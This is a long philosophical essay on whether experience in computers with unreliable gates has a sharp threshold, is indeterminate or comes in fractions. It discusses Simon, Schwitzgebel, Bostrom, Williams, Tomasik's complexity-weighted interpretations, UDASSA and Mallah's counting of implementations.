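The best argument that partial implementation reduces the content of experience is Mallah's partial brain, but it applies only when the shortfall affects some parts more than others. All the gates in this computer are equally unreliable, which leaves a sharp threshold, indeterminacy or fractional experience.

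### Why experience might need a sharp threshold

Consciousness seems to be either present or absent. A review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* compares it to a light, which is definitely on even when it is dim. The blog post *The Negative Semantic Argument* makes the same point about waking up, since it is definitely like something to be only partly awake.

Simon (2017), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, turns this intuition into an argument. He begins with ordinary vague words. A man who is 5'10" is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of average European men, and someone who earns $200,000 a year is a borderline case of "rich" in some settings. Each description shows a competent speaker why the case is borderline, rather than just stating that it is. Simon calls this a positive characterization and holds that every borderline case of every predicate has one.

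He then appeals to zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no experiences. Many philosophers think zombies are conceivable, meaning that nobody could rule them out by reasoning from the physical facts alone. If so, no physical or functional description can positively characterize borderline consciousness, because it would have to rule out that the thing definitely has no experiences. For example, "gates that are right 80% of the time" is compatible with both a definite toothache and a definite lack of one.

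Descriptions of what an experience is like don't provide a borderline case of consciousness either. Tye once suggested the case of someone who hears quieter and quieter sounds through headphones until they are unsure whether they heard anything. Simon replies that hearing could still stop at an exact point, even if the listener can't tell where. He concludes that "phenomenally conscious", which describes anything that has experiences, has no borderline cases.

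Simon's argument builds on earlier work by Michael Antony. As Schwitzgebel explains it, Antony thinks that to understand a vague concept, we must be able to imagine a series that runs gradually from clear non-cases to clear cases. For baldness, we can vary the amount of hair. Antony finds no comparable feature to vary for consciousness. Having a point of view implies being conscious, so it can't be present in the non-cases. Brain structure doesn't work either, because our concept of consciousness is neutral about whether brain structure is what matters.

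A computationalist might reply that consciousness depends on degree of implementation as baldness depends on number of hairs. We can easily imagine a series of computers with worse and worse gates, and a computationalist would say that it runs from clear cases of consciousness to clear non-cases. But Antony could answer that this relies on a theory of consciousness, and someone can have the concept without accepting the theory. Simon's argument also applies to many computationalists, because they can agree that zombies are conceivable. Bostrom, for example, assumes only that the right program would in fact produce experiences, not that this is a necessary truth.

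If Simon is right, a theory on which a mind exists when a system implements a computation "well enough" can only be approximately correct, because "well enough" is vague. The complete theory would have to replace that phrase with an exact condition. Simon admits that his argument gives materialists no way to find one.

Simon allows, however, that an experience can be more or less intense, and that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. A coarse emulation of the dental patient could therefore definitely have an experience, but one that is only a borderline case of toothache. Simon also doesn't try to rule out kinds of indeterminacy other than vagueness. And he makes an exception in case consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of matter, since we may one day have concepts of this nature that let us describe borderline cases.

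Schwitzgebel replies that Antony and Simon show only the limits of our concept of consciousness. People in 1500 might have thought that gold shaded gradually into lead and that the line between living and lifeless things was sharp. Both ideas were roughly the reverse of the truth, but the words "gold" and "alive" still picked out real features of the world. Similarly, "conscious" could refer to something that has borderline cases, even if we can't yet describe them. Antony thinks our concept might become graded as we learn more, so he and Schwitzgebel may not disagree much.

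This reply seems right about Simon's first step. We can see why a man of 5'10" is borderline tall because we know that tallness depends on height. Nobody yet knows what consciousness depends on, so we should expect to be bad at describing borderline cases of it, whether or not any exist.

The threshold could also be sharp because of how vague words work. Epistemicists hold that every vague word, including "bald" and "green", has an exact boundary, though we can't know where it is. On this view, a computer at 0.6 is definitely on one side of the boundary for "conscious". But Schwitzgebel notes that we don't usually care much exactly where "green" ends. If the boundary for "conscious" is of the same kind, it would be strange to care enormously whether a computer is at 0.599 or 0.601. A threshold that matters as much as the presence or absence of pain would have to be a real discontinuity in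 nature.

### Borderline experiences

Schwitzgebel argues that there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems, or some systems are borderline cases. Most people reject the first two, and Bostrom's premises exclude them for the computers with unreliable gates. So the case for borderline experiences depends on the objections to a sharp line.

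Natural changes that look sudden turn out to be gradual up close. Water freezes at 0 °C and an overloaded beam snaps, but both pass through intermediate states. Many properties also change together in these cases. Water, for example, becomes hard and stops flowing when it freezes. If consciousness began as abruptly as water freezes, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change abruptly too. Schwitzgebel finds no such general pattern when people fall asleep or go under anaesthesia, in fetal development, or across animal species. A sharp threshold would therefore require consciousness to appear suddenly while almost nothing else changes. Consciousness would then be cut off from its physical basis and from our evidence for it, and would make little difference to what anyone does.

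Another defence is that only a tiny amount of consciousness appears at the line. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, since having a single penny is definitely different from having no money but buys almost nothing. He objects that it is hard to say which creatures would have so little consciousness. A lizard can see a complex scene, so if it has any visual experience, it presumably experiences more than one grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. We would have to look at extremely simple systems to find a plausible candidate, and would end up close to the view that everything is conscious.

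On a lucky run, the gates' reliability has no effect on what the computer does, so crossing a sharp threshold of reliability would change the experience and nothing else. But this objection also applies to the fractional view. Anyone who thinks reliability matters on such runs has to accept a difference in experience without any difference in what the computer does, and a sharp threshold only makes the difference in experience larger.

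The main objection to borderline experiences is that nobody can imagine one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson illustrate it with Marcel, who tastes a madeleine, feels the warmth of his tea and remembers his childhood bedroom. If we take away the taste and the warmth, then reduce the memory to a glimmering flame and then to a vague glow, he still has an experience at each step. When we take away the glow, no experience is left, and we never seem to have passed through a state in between.

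Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the objection makes a contradictory demand. To imagine what a borderline experience is like, we would have to imagine something definite, but there is nothing definite that it is like. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking through a filter that shows only men who are definitely bald. The filter would hide any borderline cases, so not seeing them wouldn't show that there are none. Schwitzgebel and Nelson add that creatures that often passed through borderline states of experience might have a word for them, such as "mizzy".

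This is a good answer to the charge that borderline experiences are impossible, but it gives no positive reason to believe in them. That reason has to come from the problems with a sharp line. Schwitzgebel suggests we might find borderline experiences when images are shown briefly. People usually see an image shown for 200 milliseconds before another replaces it, and usually don't see one shown for 30 milliseconds. At durations in between, they are often unsure, and perhaps there is sometimes no fact about whether they consciously saw it.

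Indeterminacy can also arise without a scale. According to Schwitzgebel, David Papineau compares "consciousness" to a word for whale oil in a community that starts using a petroleum product that looks and works the same. Past use of the word may not settle whether it covers the new product, and past use of "consciousness" may not settle whether it refers to a brain state or to the functional state that has always accompanied it. A computationalist could say the same about the dispute over unused transitions. If people have never used "toothache" in a way that distinguishes going through the right states from being disposed to go through them, there may be no fact about which one a toothache requires. Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness is indeterminate in this way, because he thinks the word picks out one obvious feature that all our experiences share.

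### Seven-eighths of a subject

Schwitzgebel and Nelson extend the argument to the number of conscious subjects. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together, like Marcel's taste, warmth and memory. On their view, the number of subjects can be indeterminate or an exact fraction such as 0.3589.

They give an example from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its other systems. Suppose we knew that a workspace of size 1,000 gives zero subjects and one of size 2,000 gives exactly one. If the sizes in between are definitely intermediate, we could describe them with numbers between 0 and 1. If they are indeterminate, a number such as 0.9 could instead show how close a case is to being definitely one subject.

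A single number can be misleading when there may be more than one subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine an AI system made up of a large computer in orbit and 200 robots on a planet. If the connections between them are rich enough, there is plausibly one subject with many bodies. If the connections are sparse, there may be 201 subjects. In a case halfway between, saying that there are 101 subjects would be misleading because it suggests 101 separate individuals. Bostrom's figure of 1.78 for two imperfectly insulated computers makes more sense, since both have exactly the same experience and the only question is how much of it there is.

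Two subjects might also share some of their experiences. Suppose two alien brains have a million experiences each and share only the faint sound of a distant motor. They seem to be two subjects. If they instead share a million experiences, except that one sees a green dot and the other a red one, they seem more like one slightly divided subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that if the first pair of brains gradually grew together into the second, there would at some stage be neither definitely one subject nor definitely two. This matters for counting pains, because a shared toothache is one toothache however many subjects we count.

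Not every theory allows such cases. Schwitzgebel and Nelson acknowledge that the mathematics of integrated information theory always gives a whole number of subjects, which they consider a fault because a tiny change in a system's structure can then greatly change the number. *Degrees of Consciousness*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, similarly says that whether some creatures are more conscious than others depends on which theory is correct, though perhaps most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees.

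Bostrom's fractional minds differ from the partial subjects that Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe. On their account, a subject between zero and one has no wholly conscious experiences, which is why nobody can imagine being such a subject. But we can easily imagine 0.6 of a toothache in Bostrom's sense, because it feels exactly like a whole toothache.

### Fractions as a replacement for a blunt concept

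A fractional quantity avoids some of the problems with both a sharp threshold and indeterminacy. Simon's argument doesn't exclude it, because a computer with 0.6 of a toothache definitely has an experience and so isn't a borderline case. Bostrom points out that fractions are compatible even with epistemicism. Every system might either have experience or lack it, and those that have it might have different amounts, just as sticks have different lengths.

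Fractional experience also avoids a problem with the Luminous Penny View, which is implausible for lizards because it gives a creature with rich vision an extremely simple experience. A very small quantity of experience can still be complex. A computer with a thousandth of a toothache would experience the ache, the drill and the smell of the dentist's gloves in full detail, but only a thousandth as much.

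Bostrom would allow fractional numbers of experiences even if there is no fact about whether a computer has a toothache, because our ordinary concept of a mind may be "too blunt" for such cases. With fractional numbers, we could state definite truths that we can't state using the ordinary concept.

Using a number to describe the gates more precisely doesn't commit us to the stronger claim that fractions of experience exist. We can replace "bald" with an exact hair count, but three men who are each a third of the way to baldness don't add up to one bald man. Similarly, we can't conclude that two computers at 0.6 contain more pain than one ordinary patient. We could also make the concept of a mind exact by declaring that minds begin at 0.5. To prefer fractions, we need a reason to think that they track how much pain there is, and the only one Bostrom gives is his argument that a gradual change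 in the gates should change the experience gradually.

### One full pain or two at 0.6

Suppose a technician has time to stop either one toothache in a patient whose computer has perfect gates or two in patients whose computers have a degree of implementation of 0.6. Each toothache would be 10 units bad if fully implemented, and we assume that the badness of separate pains adds up.

| View | Relief from helping the one | Relief from helping the two |
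|---|---|---|
| Quantity of pain equals degree of implementation | 10 | 12 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Threshold at 0.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Threshold equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 10 | 12 on average |
| No fact about pain at 0.6 | 10 | No fact about whether it is 20 or 0 |

The fourth row assumes a 60% chance that the threshold is below 0.6, which would make both pains real, and a 40% chance that neither is real. The average is 0.6 × 20 = 12, the same as on the fractional view. This agreement depends on assumptions we could easily change. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, it has only a 20% chance of being below 0.6, and helping the two is worth 4 on average. If the quantity of pain follows the entropy formula instead of 2*p* − 1, gates that are right 80% of the time give 0.28 of a pain each, and helping the two is worth 5.6. In either case,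 the technician should help the one patient.

Any curve that rises from 0 to 1 can represent either view. Its height at 0.6 can be the quantity of pain there or the probability that the threshold is no higher than 0.6. Someone who only maximises expected relief would make the same choice on both readings. But on the fractional view, the technician is certain to prevent 12 units of pain by helping the two, while with an unknown threshold there is a 40% chance that helping them prevents nothing. A cautious technician might then prefer the option that is certain to prevent 10.

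The unknown threshold also makes research valuable. If the technician could find the threshold before choosing, there would be a 60% chance of learning that both pains are real and preventing 20 units, and a 40% chance of learning that they aren't and preventing 10. That would prevent 16 units on average instead of 12, so the information is worth 4 units of relief. On the fractional view with a known formula, research would add nothing because the technician would already know how much pain each choice prevents.

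If the patients' experiences have less content, the amount of pain we prevent by helping them depends on what is missing. If the two patients feel the ache but don't hear the drill, helping them prevents 20 units of pain, or slightly less if hearing the drill would have made the ache worse. If they hear the drill but don't feel the ache, helping them prevents almost no pain. The technician can't tell from the figure 0.6 which content is missing.

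### Choosing when there is no fact

It is less obvious what the technician should do if there is no fact about whether the two patients are in pain. Williams considers a similar problem about personal identity in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014). A selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and a man called Omega will come out. The machine changes people so much that there is no fact about whether Alpha and Omega are the same person. If Alpha invests $100 now, Omega will get thousands. The investment is an excellent deal for Alpha if he is Omega and a waste of money otherwise.

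If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, he could average over the two outcomes. With Williams's figures, investing would be worth 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. But if there is no fact about whether he survives, he has no probabilities to use as weights. Williams instead considers sharpenings, which are acceptable ways of drawing the line in borderline cases. Alpha survives on some sharpenings and not on others. Williams's basic rule, which he calls Caprice, permits any action that is best on at least one sharpening.

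In the technician's case, each sharpening sets the threshold for pain at an acceptable value. Helping the two patients is best if that value is below 0.6, and helping the one is best if it is above, so Caprice permits either. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which people choose at random, with the probability of each action equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it. If 60% of the sharpenings put the threshold below 0.6, the technician should help the two patients with a probability of 60%. Someone who was 60% confident that the two patients were in pain would instead help them every time.

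The difference grows when more is at stake. Suppose the choice is between one full pain and a thousand at 0.6. Helping the thousand is clearly better on the fractional view, and also with a confidence of 60%. But under Randomize the technician would still help the one patient 40% of the time, because the share of sharpenings in favour of each action hasn't changed. This is hard to accept, and it would be more natural to count each borderline pain for something and help the larger group once it is large enough. Williams discusses such a policy for Alpha, who might invest only if Omega's reward is big enough. He thinks it fits best with the theory that statements can be true to a degree, which he doesn't adopt. He also warns that different kinds of indeterminacy may call for different responses, so his rule for personal identity may not be right for pain.

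Random choices can also conflict over time. Suppose the technician is about to help the one patient, and switching to the two would cause someone else one unit of pain. Switching is best on the sharpenings with a low threshold. Once the technician has switched, switching back for another unit of pain is best on the sharpenings with a high threshold. A technician who does both ends up helping the one patient and has caused two units of pain for nothing, which is a bad result on every sharpening. Williams proposes that each choice rules out the sharpenings on which it was wrong, so after switching to the two patients, the technician has to keep treating their pain as real.

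Adam Elga raised a harder problem for this proposal. Suppose the technician can wait five minutes before choosing, and waiting will relieve one extra unit of pain elsewhere. Waiting seems clearly worthwhile, since both options will still be open. But the technician expects to choose at random later, with a 0.6 chance of helping the two and a 0.4 chance of helping the one. On a sharpening with a low threshold, helping the two now is worth 20, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 + 1 = 17. On a sharpening with a high threshold, helping the one now is worth 10, while waiting is worth 0.4 × 10 + 1 = 5. Waiting is not the best option on any sharpening, so the rule forbids it.

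Williams agrees that waiting is the right choice and looks for ways his theory could allow it. The technician could decide now what to do in five minutes, so that the later choice wouldn't be random. But people can't plan for everything that might happen in the meantime. On another version of the theory, people who have to act arbitrarily make up their minds about the unsettled question. The technician would then come to believe that the two patients are in pain, or that they are not, without learning anything new about them.

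## Weighting experience by the quality of the implementation

Tomasik denies that there is a hidden fact about whether the two patients are in pain, so on his view the technician has to decide how much to care about each computer rather than find a threshold. He proposes considering every possible interpretation of a computation at once and giving the better ones more weight.

### A sum over all interpretations

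Tomasik's formula for the moral value of a physical system *p* is:

value of *p* = Σᵢ *V*(*c*(*p*, *i*)) × *w*(*p*, *i*, *c*(*p*, *i*))

Here *i* is an interpretation, or mapping, and *c*(*p*, *i*) is the computation the system *p* performs under it. *V* is the moral value of that computation, and *w* is the implementation weight. We multiply value by weight for each interpretation and add up the results. The weights for each system add up to one.

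Suppose a computer had only three interpretations. Under one, it is the dental patient in pain, with a value of −10 and a weight of 0.6. Under another, it is a payroll program, with a value of 0 and a weight of 0.3. Under the third, it is someone enjoying a cup of tea, with a value of 5 and a weight of 0.1. The computer's overall value is then −6 + 0 + 0.5 = −5.5.

Contrived mappings should get less weight. An ordinary mapping for a chip treats voltages the same way everywhere, while a contrived one might have a separate rule for each wire and hide a whole program in those rules. Tomasik suggests measuring how contrived a mapping is by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that turns a full physical description of the system into a description of the computation's states. Millhouse used Kolmogorov complexity only to rank interpretations, but Tomasik makes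 the weight proportional to 2^−*K*, so each extra bit halves it.

Reliability also counts, for the reason Chalmers gave against Putnam, so an interpretation that fits a rock only by luck gets less weight.

Tomasik illustrates counterfactual behaviour with a program: if the wind is blowing in London, Santa Claus visits New York, and otherwise the Earth orbits the sun. On a calm day, the world follows the second branch correctly. But Santa wouldn't have come on a windy day, so interpreting the world as running this program gets a low weight. Under Chalmers's definition, the weight would be zero. Tomasik shares Bishop's doubts about branches that never run, and would rather not require correct counterfactual behaviour.

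He also considers favouring mappings that use natural quantities. Putting one atom next to another represents 1 + 1 = 2 quite directly. A machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010 could be doing the same sum, but it turns 8 and 8 into 4 if we read the digits from right to left, or 14 and 14 into 13 if we instead swap the 0s and 1s. A preference for simple mappings may already cover this factor, since a binary mapping has to specify how to read the digits.

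A system's behaviour can help us choose between such readings. Suppose a learning program takes an action three times, receives the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111, and keeps taking the action. It then receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and stops taking it. The simplest explanation is that numbers beginning with 1 are negative, as in a common computer format. The last three rewards are then −1, −5 and −8, rather than 15, 11 and 8. If rewards and punishments matter morally, the choice of format determines whether we think those three were good or bad for the program.

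Tomasik thinks functionalism is still meaningful even though it requires interpretation. With a sufficiently contrived way of carving up matter, every large block of marble contains a table, but nobody concludes that there are no tables. Good interpretations also help us make predictions. If a model of a dog's brain shows that the dog is thirsty, we can expect it to look for its water bowl, whereas mapping the same thirst onto the molecules of a wall doesn't help us predict where those molecules will go next.

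The requirement that the weights add up to one is harder to defend. It means that giving one interpretation more weight leaves less for the others, although several can be correct at once. Percy's circuit really is an "and" gate, an "exclusive or" gate and an adder. If someone starts a clock program on the patient's computer, the new interpretation lowers the weight of the old one, and the toothache counts for less although nothing has happened to the patient. Tomasik compares choosing an interpretation to choosing a scientific theory by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. But we use Occam's razor to choose between theories that can't all be true. It would be better to drop the requirement and use 2^−*K* directly, since these weights have a finite total if no program is the beginning of another.

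### What a contrived mapping costs

To calculate the simplicity penalty for the three-switch machine, suppose a counter advances by one every second and we want to map its readings to the machine's run from 001. The obvious method is to list the machine's state for each reading. Each state takes three bits, so a list for 100 steps takes 300 bits and gets a weight of 2^−300, or about 5 × 10^−91.

But the mapping could contain the machine's transition table instead. The table has eight rows with a three-bit successor in each. If the rows are in a fixed order, we need to write down only the successors, which takes 24 bits. We also need some bits for the starting state and for the instruction to apply the table once per tick, but their number doesn't depend on how long the counter runs.

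| Steps | Bits for a list of states | Weight of the list | Bits for the table | Weight of the table, ignoring the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 9 × 10^−10 | 24 | 6 × 10^−8 |
| 100 | 300 | 5 × 10^−91 | 24 | 6 × 10^−8 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 × 10^−904 | 24 | 6 × 10^−8 |

The penalty for a trivial match is therefore limited to roughly the length of the mind's program. Once the mapping contains that program, the physical system only has to indicate which step the computation has reached. A rock can do this if something in it changes steadily enough to serve as a clock. For a mind with a program of 1,000 bits, the weight is at least about 10^−301, ignoring the constant. A human mind would presumably need a far longer program and get a far smaller weight, but the penalty for a trivial match to a year of toothache would be hardly larger than the penalty for a match to a second of it.

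Inputs make the mapping longer. With the button, the machine's table has sixteen rows and takes 48 bits. If someone presses the button at random, the mapping also has to record whether it was up or down at each step, so 100 steps take 148 bits plus the constant, and the total grows with each further step. A mapping that matches a rock to one particular patient's life likewise has to contain everything unpredictable that the patient sees and hears. It can contain much less if any patient will do, because the patient can then be one who sits in a dark, quiet room.

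We could penalize a mapping for its running time as well as its length. To find the state at step 100, the contrived mapping has to carry out 300 switch updates, whereas a mapping for three real switches only has to read three voltages. If we divide the weight by the number of operations, the contrived mapping's weight falls as the run gets longer. But it falls only in inverse proportion to the length of the run, while a mapping that lists the states loses half its weight with every bit of the list.

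### Minds that are hard to find

Tomasik credits the general idea of such a measure to Paul Almond, a former programmer who wrote about minds and computation. Almond defended it on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on steven0461's post *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009). In Almond's view, a mind exists wherever some program could find it in a physical system. A mind that takes a longer program to find exists with less "measure", because a smaller share of all possible programs would find something like it.

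Having less measure only affects what you should expect, and doesn't feel like anything. If you could be in either of two situations, and your measure in one is a thousandth of your measure in the other, you should think you are probably in the one where you have more measure. In this respect, measure resembles Bostrom's quantity of experience.

Almond asks us to imagine a mind in a virtual world that gradually encrypts itself. Each step makes the mind slightly harder to detect, and the steps never end. Almond thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the mind ceases to exist when the program needed to find it is as long as the mind's own program. If the mind's program has 10^21 bits, it would be strange for the mind to be fully conscious when a program of 10^21 bits can find it and to vanish when finding it takes one bit more.

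Almond's other argument involves two simulations of you, both about to open a box. You will see a red ball in one and a blue ball in the other, and you don't know which simulation you are in. Someone then makes the blue-ball simulation harder and harder to find. If at some point you rule out being in that simulation, you need a cut-off. If you gradually lower the probability that you will see a blue ball, Almond says you have accepted his view.

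One could also keep expecting either colour with equal probability however strong the encryption gets. A 2025 essay, *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, gives a reason to think that encryption makes no difference. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so that only someone with the key can read the result. In the essay's thought experiment, credited to Scott Aaronson, a company runs brain emulations as workers and encrypts them to prevent anyone from experiencing the work. It then decrypts the results, which might include papers about consciousness. If ordinary computers can be conscious, it seems dubious that a layer of encryption would remove the experience while the key is close by. Moving the key a centimetre further away shouldn't matter either, and enough such moves will take it a light-year away. Destroying the key at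 that distance can hardly affect the emulations. The essay concludes that they are probably conscious even if no key exists.

This is a problem for Almond if a missing key makes a mind much harder to find. Suppose the key has 256 bits. While it is on a nearby disk, a short program can look it up. After someone destroys it, we could write the key into the program that finds the mind, which would reduce the mind's weight by a factor of 2^256, or about 10^77. But a short program could also try every possible key until the result looks like a mind. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the mind would lose little weight even though the search would take extremely long. If we also lower the weight for longer running times, in order to penalise trivial matches, then destroying a key a light-year away can again reduce the weight of a toothache to almost nothing.

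The commenter SilasBarta objected to Almond that interpreting a wall as a word processor is different from using a computer. The wall's molecules move at random, so we have to keep expanding the interpretation to get the right output, whereas a computer's screen and keyboard keep working the same way. SilasBarta concluded that the interpretation is the real algorithm and the wall is just noise. SilasBarta suggested that a system partly implements an algorithm only if we can learn something about the algorithm's results by studying the system.

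The table for the three switches shows that an interpretation doesn't always have to keep growing. But it stops growing only when it contains the whole algorithm, so SilasBarta's main point still holds. SilasBarta also asked what we would think of someone who sold us a computer on condition that we check every answer by hand. Almond replied that he would want his money back long before the interpretation became as long as the program, so the program's length is still not a special cut-off.

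Almond seems right about length, but encrypting a mind and finding one in a wall differ in more than length. The encrypted computer has already run the patient's program, so decryption doesn't require us to run it ourselves, whereas nothing in the wall has run it. A cut-off based on whether the physical system or the interpretation runs the program wouldn't depend on a single bit, though there may be borderline cases in which the interpretation runs part of it.

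Another commenter, loqi, asked who is supposed to do the finding. A mind might encrypt itself and share the key with a few friends, who could find it much more easily than strangers could. Almond wants to count all possible finding programs, whoever has them. But the length a program needs depends on the information it starts with, so he still has to specify a starting point.

### Random programs and numbered rooms

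The theory UDASSA ("universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption") applies a similar penalty to whole universes. Wei Dai came up with it, and Hal Finney described it in *Summary of UDASSA*.

Suppose we give a universal computer, which can run any program, a program made of random bits. The universal distribution assigns each string of bits the probability that the computer will output it. If the shortest program for a string has *K* bits, this probability is roughly 2^−*K*. Under the self-selection assumption, you should think of your present moment of experience as a random choice from all such moments. UDASSA combines the two, so you are more likely to be having an experience with a short description.

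Finney expects that the shortest programs for experiences like ours have two parts. One generates a universe, and the other picks out an observer in it. A mind in a rock would have very little measure, because the contrived mapping needed to pick it out would make the second part longer. The second part also has to specify the observer's location. Paul Christiano, who wrote about the theory in 2011, sees this as an advantage. In an infinite universe, most copies of you are so far away that specifying their location takes a very long number, which keeps the total measure finite.

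Christiano also discusses a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of you and could be split into two computers, each one atom thick. The thick computer's mind has two equally short descriptions, one for each layer, so it counts twice as much as a thin computer's mind, and splitting the computer doesn't change the total. This avoids Bostrom's question of when the second mind appears. Dai objected that, on this view, if you lived on the thick computer, you would have to be indifferent between moving to a thin one and staying with a 50% chance of being shut down. Most people would surely prefer to move, since they wouldn't notice any difference.

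The philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed in 2021 how oddly the theory can assign probabilities. Suppose many identical people wake up in numbered rooms, and the shortest way to pick out one of them is to write the room number in binary. In Carlsmith's version, each extra digit reduces the probability by a factor of three. In binary, 1 has one digit and 10 has four (1010), so you are 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

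If there are only two rooms, 1 and 2, you should be 75% confident that you are in room 1. You should then accept a bet that pays $30 if you are in room 1 and costs $70 if you are in room 2, because it is worth 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5 on average. But if both people accept, together they lose $40 every time.

Carlsmith doesn't think room numbers would determine the shortest description. It might depend on someone's height, or on a large sign nearby, and nobody knows how to find out. As a moral theory, UDASSA implies that the technician should favour whichever of two patients with equal toothaches is easier to specify. Dai himself later moved away from the theory, as he explains in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*.

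### Counting only independent implementations

In *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), Mallah tries to explain the probabilities of quantum mechanics by counting observers. He first excludes false implementations with restrictions like those that ruled out the prime-testing scale. He then defines the measure of a conscious computation as the largest number of independent implementations of it, instead of using a simplicity penalty.

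The count would be absurd without the word "independent". Suppose each switch in a machine can have any strength from 1 to 11 in either direction, and in this run all of them have strength 6. Each mapping could use a different list of allowed strengths, such as 1, 3 and 6, or just 6 and 11. There are 2^10 = 1,024 such lists that include 6, and each gives a legitimate mapping. If we counted them all, a brain with bigger switches would be equivalent to a large population, and Mallah notes that it could demand a corresponding share of voting rights.

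One test he considers is whether we could start each implementation in any of its states, whatever states the others were in. The 1,024 mappings fail this test because they all depend on the same switches. If switch A is on under one mapping, it is on under all the others that recognise its strength. By this test, the mappings count as a single implementation, while two separate computers count as two.

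A penalty for complexity would also solve this problem. Choosing one of the 1,024 lists takes about ten bits, so each list gets roughly a thousandth of the weight of a plain mapping. Together, the lists add only about as much weight as one more plain mapping.

The two approaches disagree about Christiano's thick computer. Under Mallah's test, it counts as one implementation as long as its layers have to be in the same state, so the patient loses nothing by moving to a thin computer. Once the layers can be in different states, the count must rise to two. It can't be a fraction like the 1.78 that Bostrom suggested for imperfectly insulated computers, because a count of implementations is always a whole number.

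Mallah has difficulty with how to count repetition. In 100 steps, the three-switch machine completes its cycle twenty times. If one cycle were enough for a brief twinge of pain, we would expect twenty twinges. But we can't set the second cycle's starting state independently of the first, so the test suggests that there is only one twinge. Mallah finds this strange but sees a case for it, since a repeated calculation doesn't work out anything new. He also considers adding a rule that would count every repetition, and leaves the question open.

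We also can't directly compare the numbers of implementations of two different experiences if an infinite universe contains infinitely many of each. Mallah suggests comparing the numbers within larger and larger regions of space, but the result can depend on how the regions grow. UDASSA avoids this problem, but it makes the weight of a person's experience depend on where the person is.

### Which language, and how steep a penalty?

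The length of a program depends on the language. One language might need hundreds of bits to describe a mapping from a rock to a toothache, while another might have a single symbol for it. Finney points out in the summary that the distributions for different universal computers agree to within a constant factor. In prediction, enough data can eventually outweigh that constant. But if translating between two languages takes 300 bits, their measures of how much a toothache matters can differ by a factor of up to 2^300, and we can't use data to determine which is right.

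Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, argued that an objective measure would need a uniquely suitable universal computer, and that we don't know what could make one uniquely suitable. Almond hoped to compare languages directly and find the one least biased towards any particular use. Someone replied in the LessWrong discussion that this would only replace one prejudice with another. Dai also complained that computation is only a small part of mathematics. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, had raised the related problem that the distribution gives zero probability to any device that could solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can do. This matters less to computationalists, who already expect minds to be computable.

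Even with an agreed language, the penalty may be too steep for legitimate mappings. A program that finds the simulated patient in an ordinary computer has to follow pointers and decode the numbers stored in memory. Suppose the version of the simulation with two sets of memory cells needs a mapping ten bits longer than the version that copies values back to fixed cells. The toothache in the first version would then count for about a thousandth as much. Shiller thought a disorderly memory should make us less confident that a computer is conscious, but it is hard to believe that one pointer could reduce the weight of an experience a thousandfold.

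If the weight fell much more slowly than 2^−*K*, the many contrived mappings would together outweigh the natural ones, because the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit.

The penalty also favours short and simple computations. If we call everything before noon an object's first state and everything after noon its second, then any object reliably implements a machine that changes state once. If this mapping takes 20 bits and the patient's takes 1,000, the trivial machine gets 2^980 times the weight of the patient. Tomasik suggests that the trivial machine's moral value might be small enough to offset this extra weight. But he also considers accepting that simple computations matter most in total, because ordinary matter contains so many of them.

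### Why the weights drift towards physics

Tomasik's most ambitious suggestion is to calculate the weights using Bayes' theorem. We pretend that a computation, paired with an interpretation, generated everything the physical system did. The weight is proportional to the probability of that behaviour given the pair, multiplied by a prior probability that favours simple pairs.

This lets us compare errors with contrivance, which neither Mallah's rules nor Millhouse's ranking allowed. The three-switch machine with 99% reliable switches has a 0.05 chance of getting through 100 steps without errors, which reduces the weight as much as adding about four bits to the mapping. Each error reduces the weight as much as adding another 6.6 bits. A natural mapping with a few errors therefore gets far more weight than an error-free mapping that needs a 300-bit list.

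Unfortunately, the method rewards computations for predicting every physical detail. The patient's program might predict whether a voltage counts as 0 or 1, but the laws of physics also predict its exact value. Suppose a physical theory of the computer takes 10,000 more bits to write down than the patient's program and mapping, but predicts 100 more bits of detail at each step. After 100 steps, the two have equal weight. One step later, the physical theory has 2^100, or about 10^30, times the weight. Tomasik recognises that the best interpretation of almost any system might be that it follows the laws of physics. That interpretation is true, but it doesn't help us identify the patient's toothache in the computer's activity.

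If we scored only the details that matter to the mind, such as whether each voltage counts as a 0 or a 1, we would have to choose those details before calculating the weights, even though we wanted to use the weights to help make that choice.

### Whether being easy to find should matter

Someone who believes there is a fact about pain will find it hardest to explain why a toothache should matter less if it takes longer to describe. Almond answers that a mind that is easy to find is almost like a larger number of minds. But a hospital directory makes patients easier to find without adding to their pain. Reliability at least concerns how the computer running the mind works, whereas the length of a description also depends on the language used and on what else is in the world.

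Treating the weights as probabilities that the patient is in pain makes sense for a contrived mapping, because the mapping's complexity is some evidence that the system isn't doing the computing. But for an encrypted patient, a weight of 10^−77 would mean near-certainty that there was no toothache, and the essay on encryption gives good reasons to doubt that.

Anyone who accepts Bostrom's fractional quantities and also weights experience by the quality of its implementation risks counting unreliability twice. For example, 0.98 of a toothache with a weight of 0.98 would count as only about 0.96 of a toothache. Tomasik avoids this because he applies only the weight.

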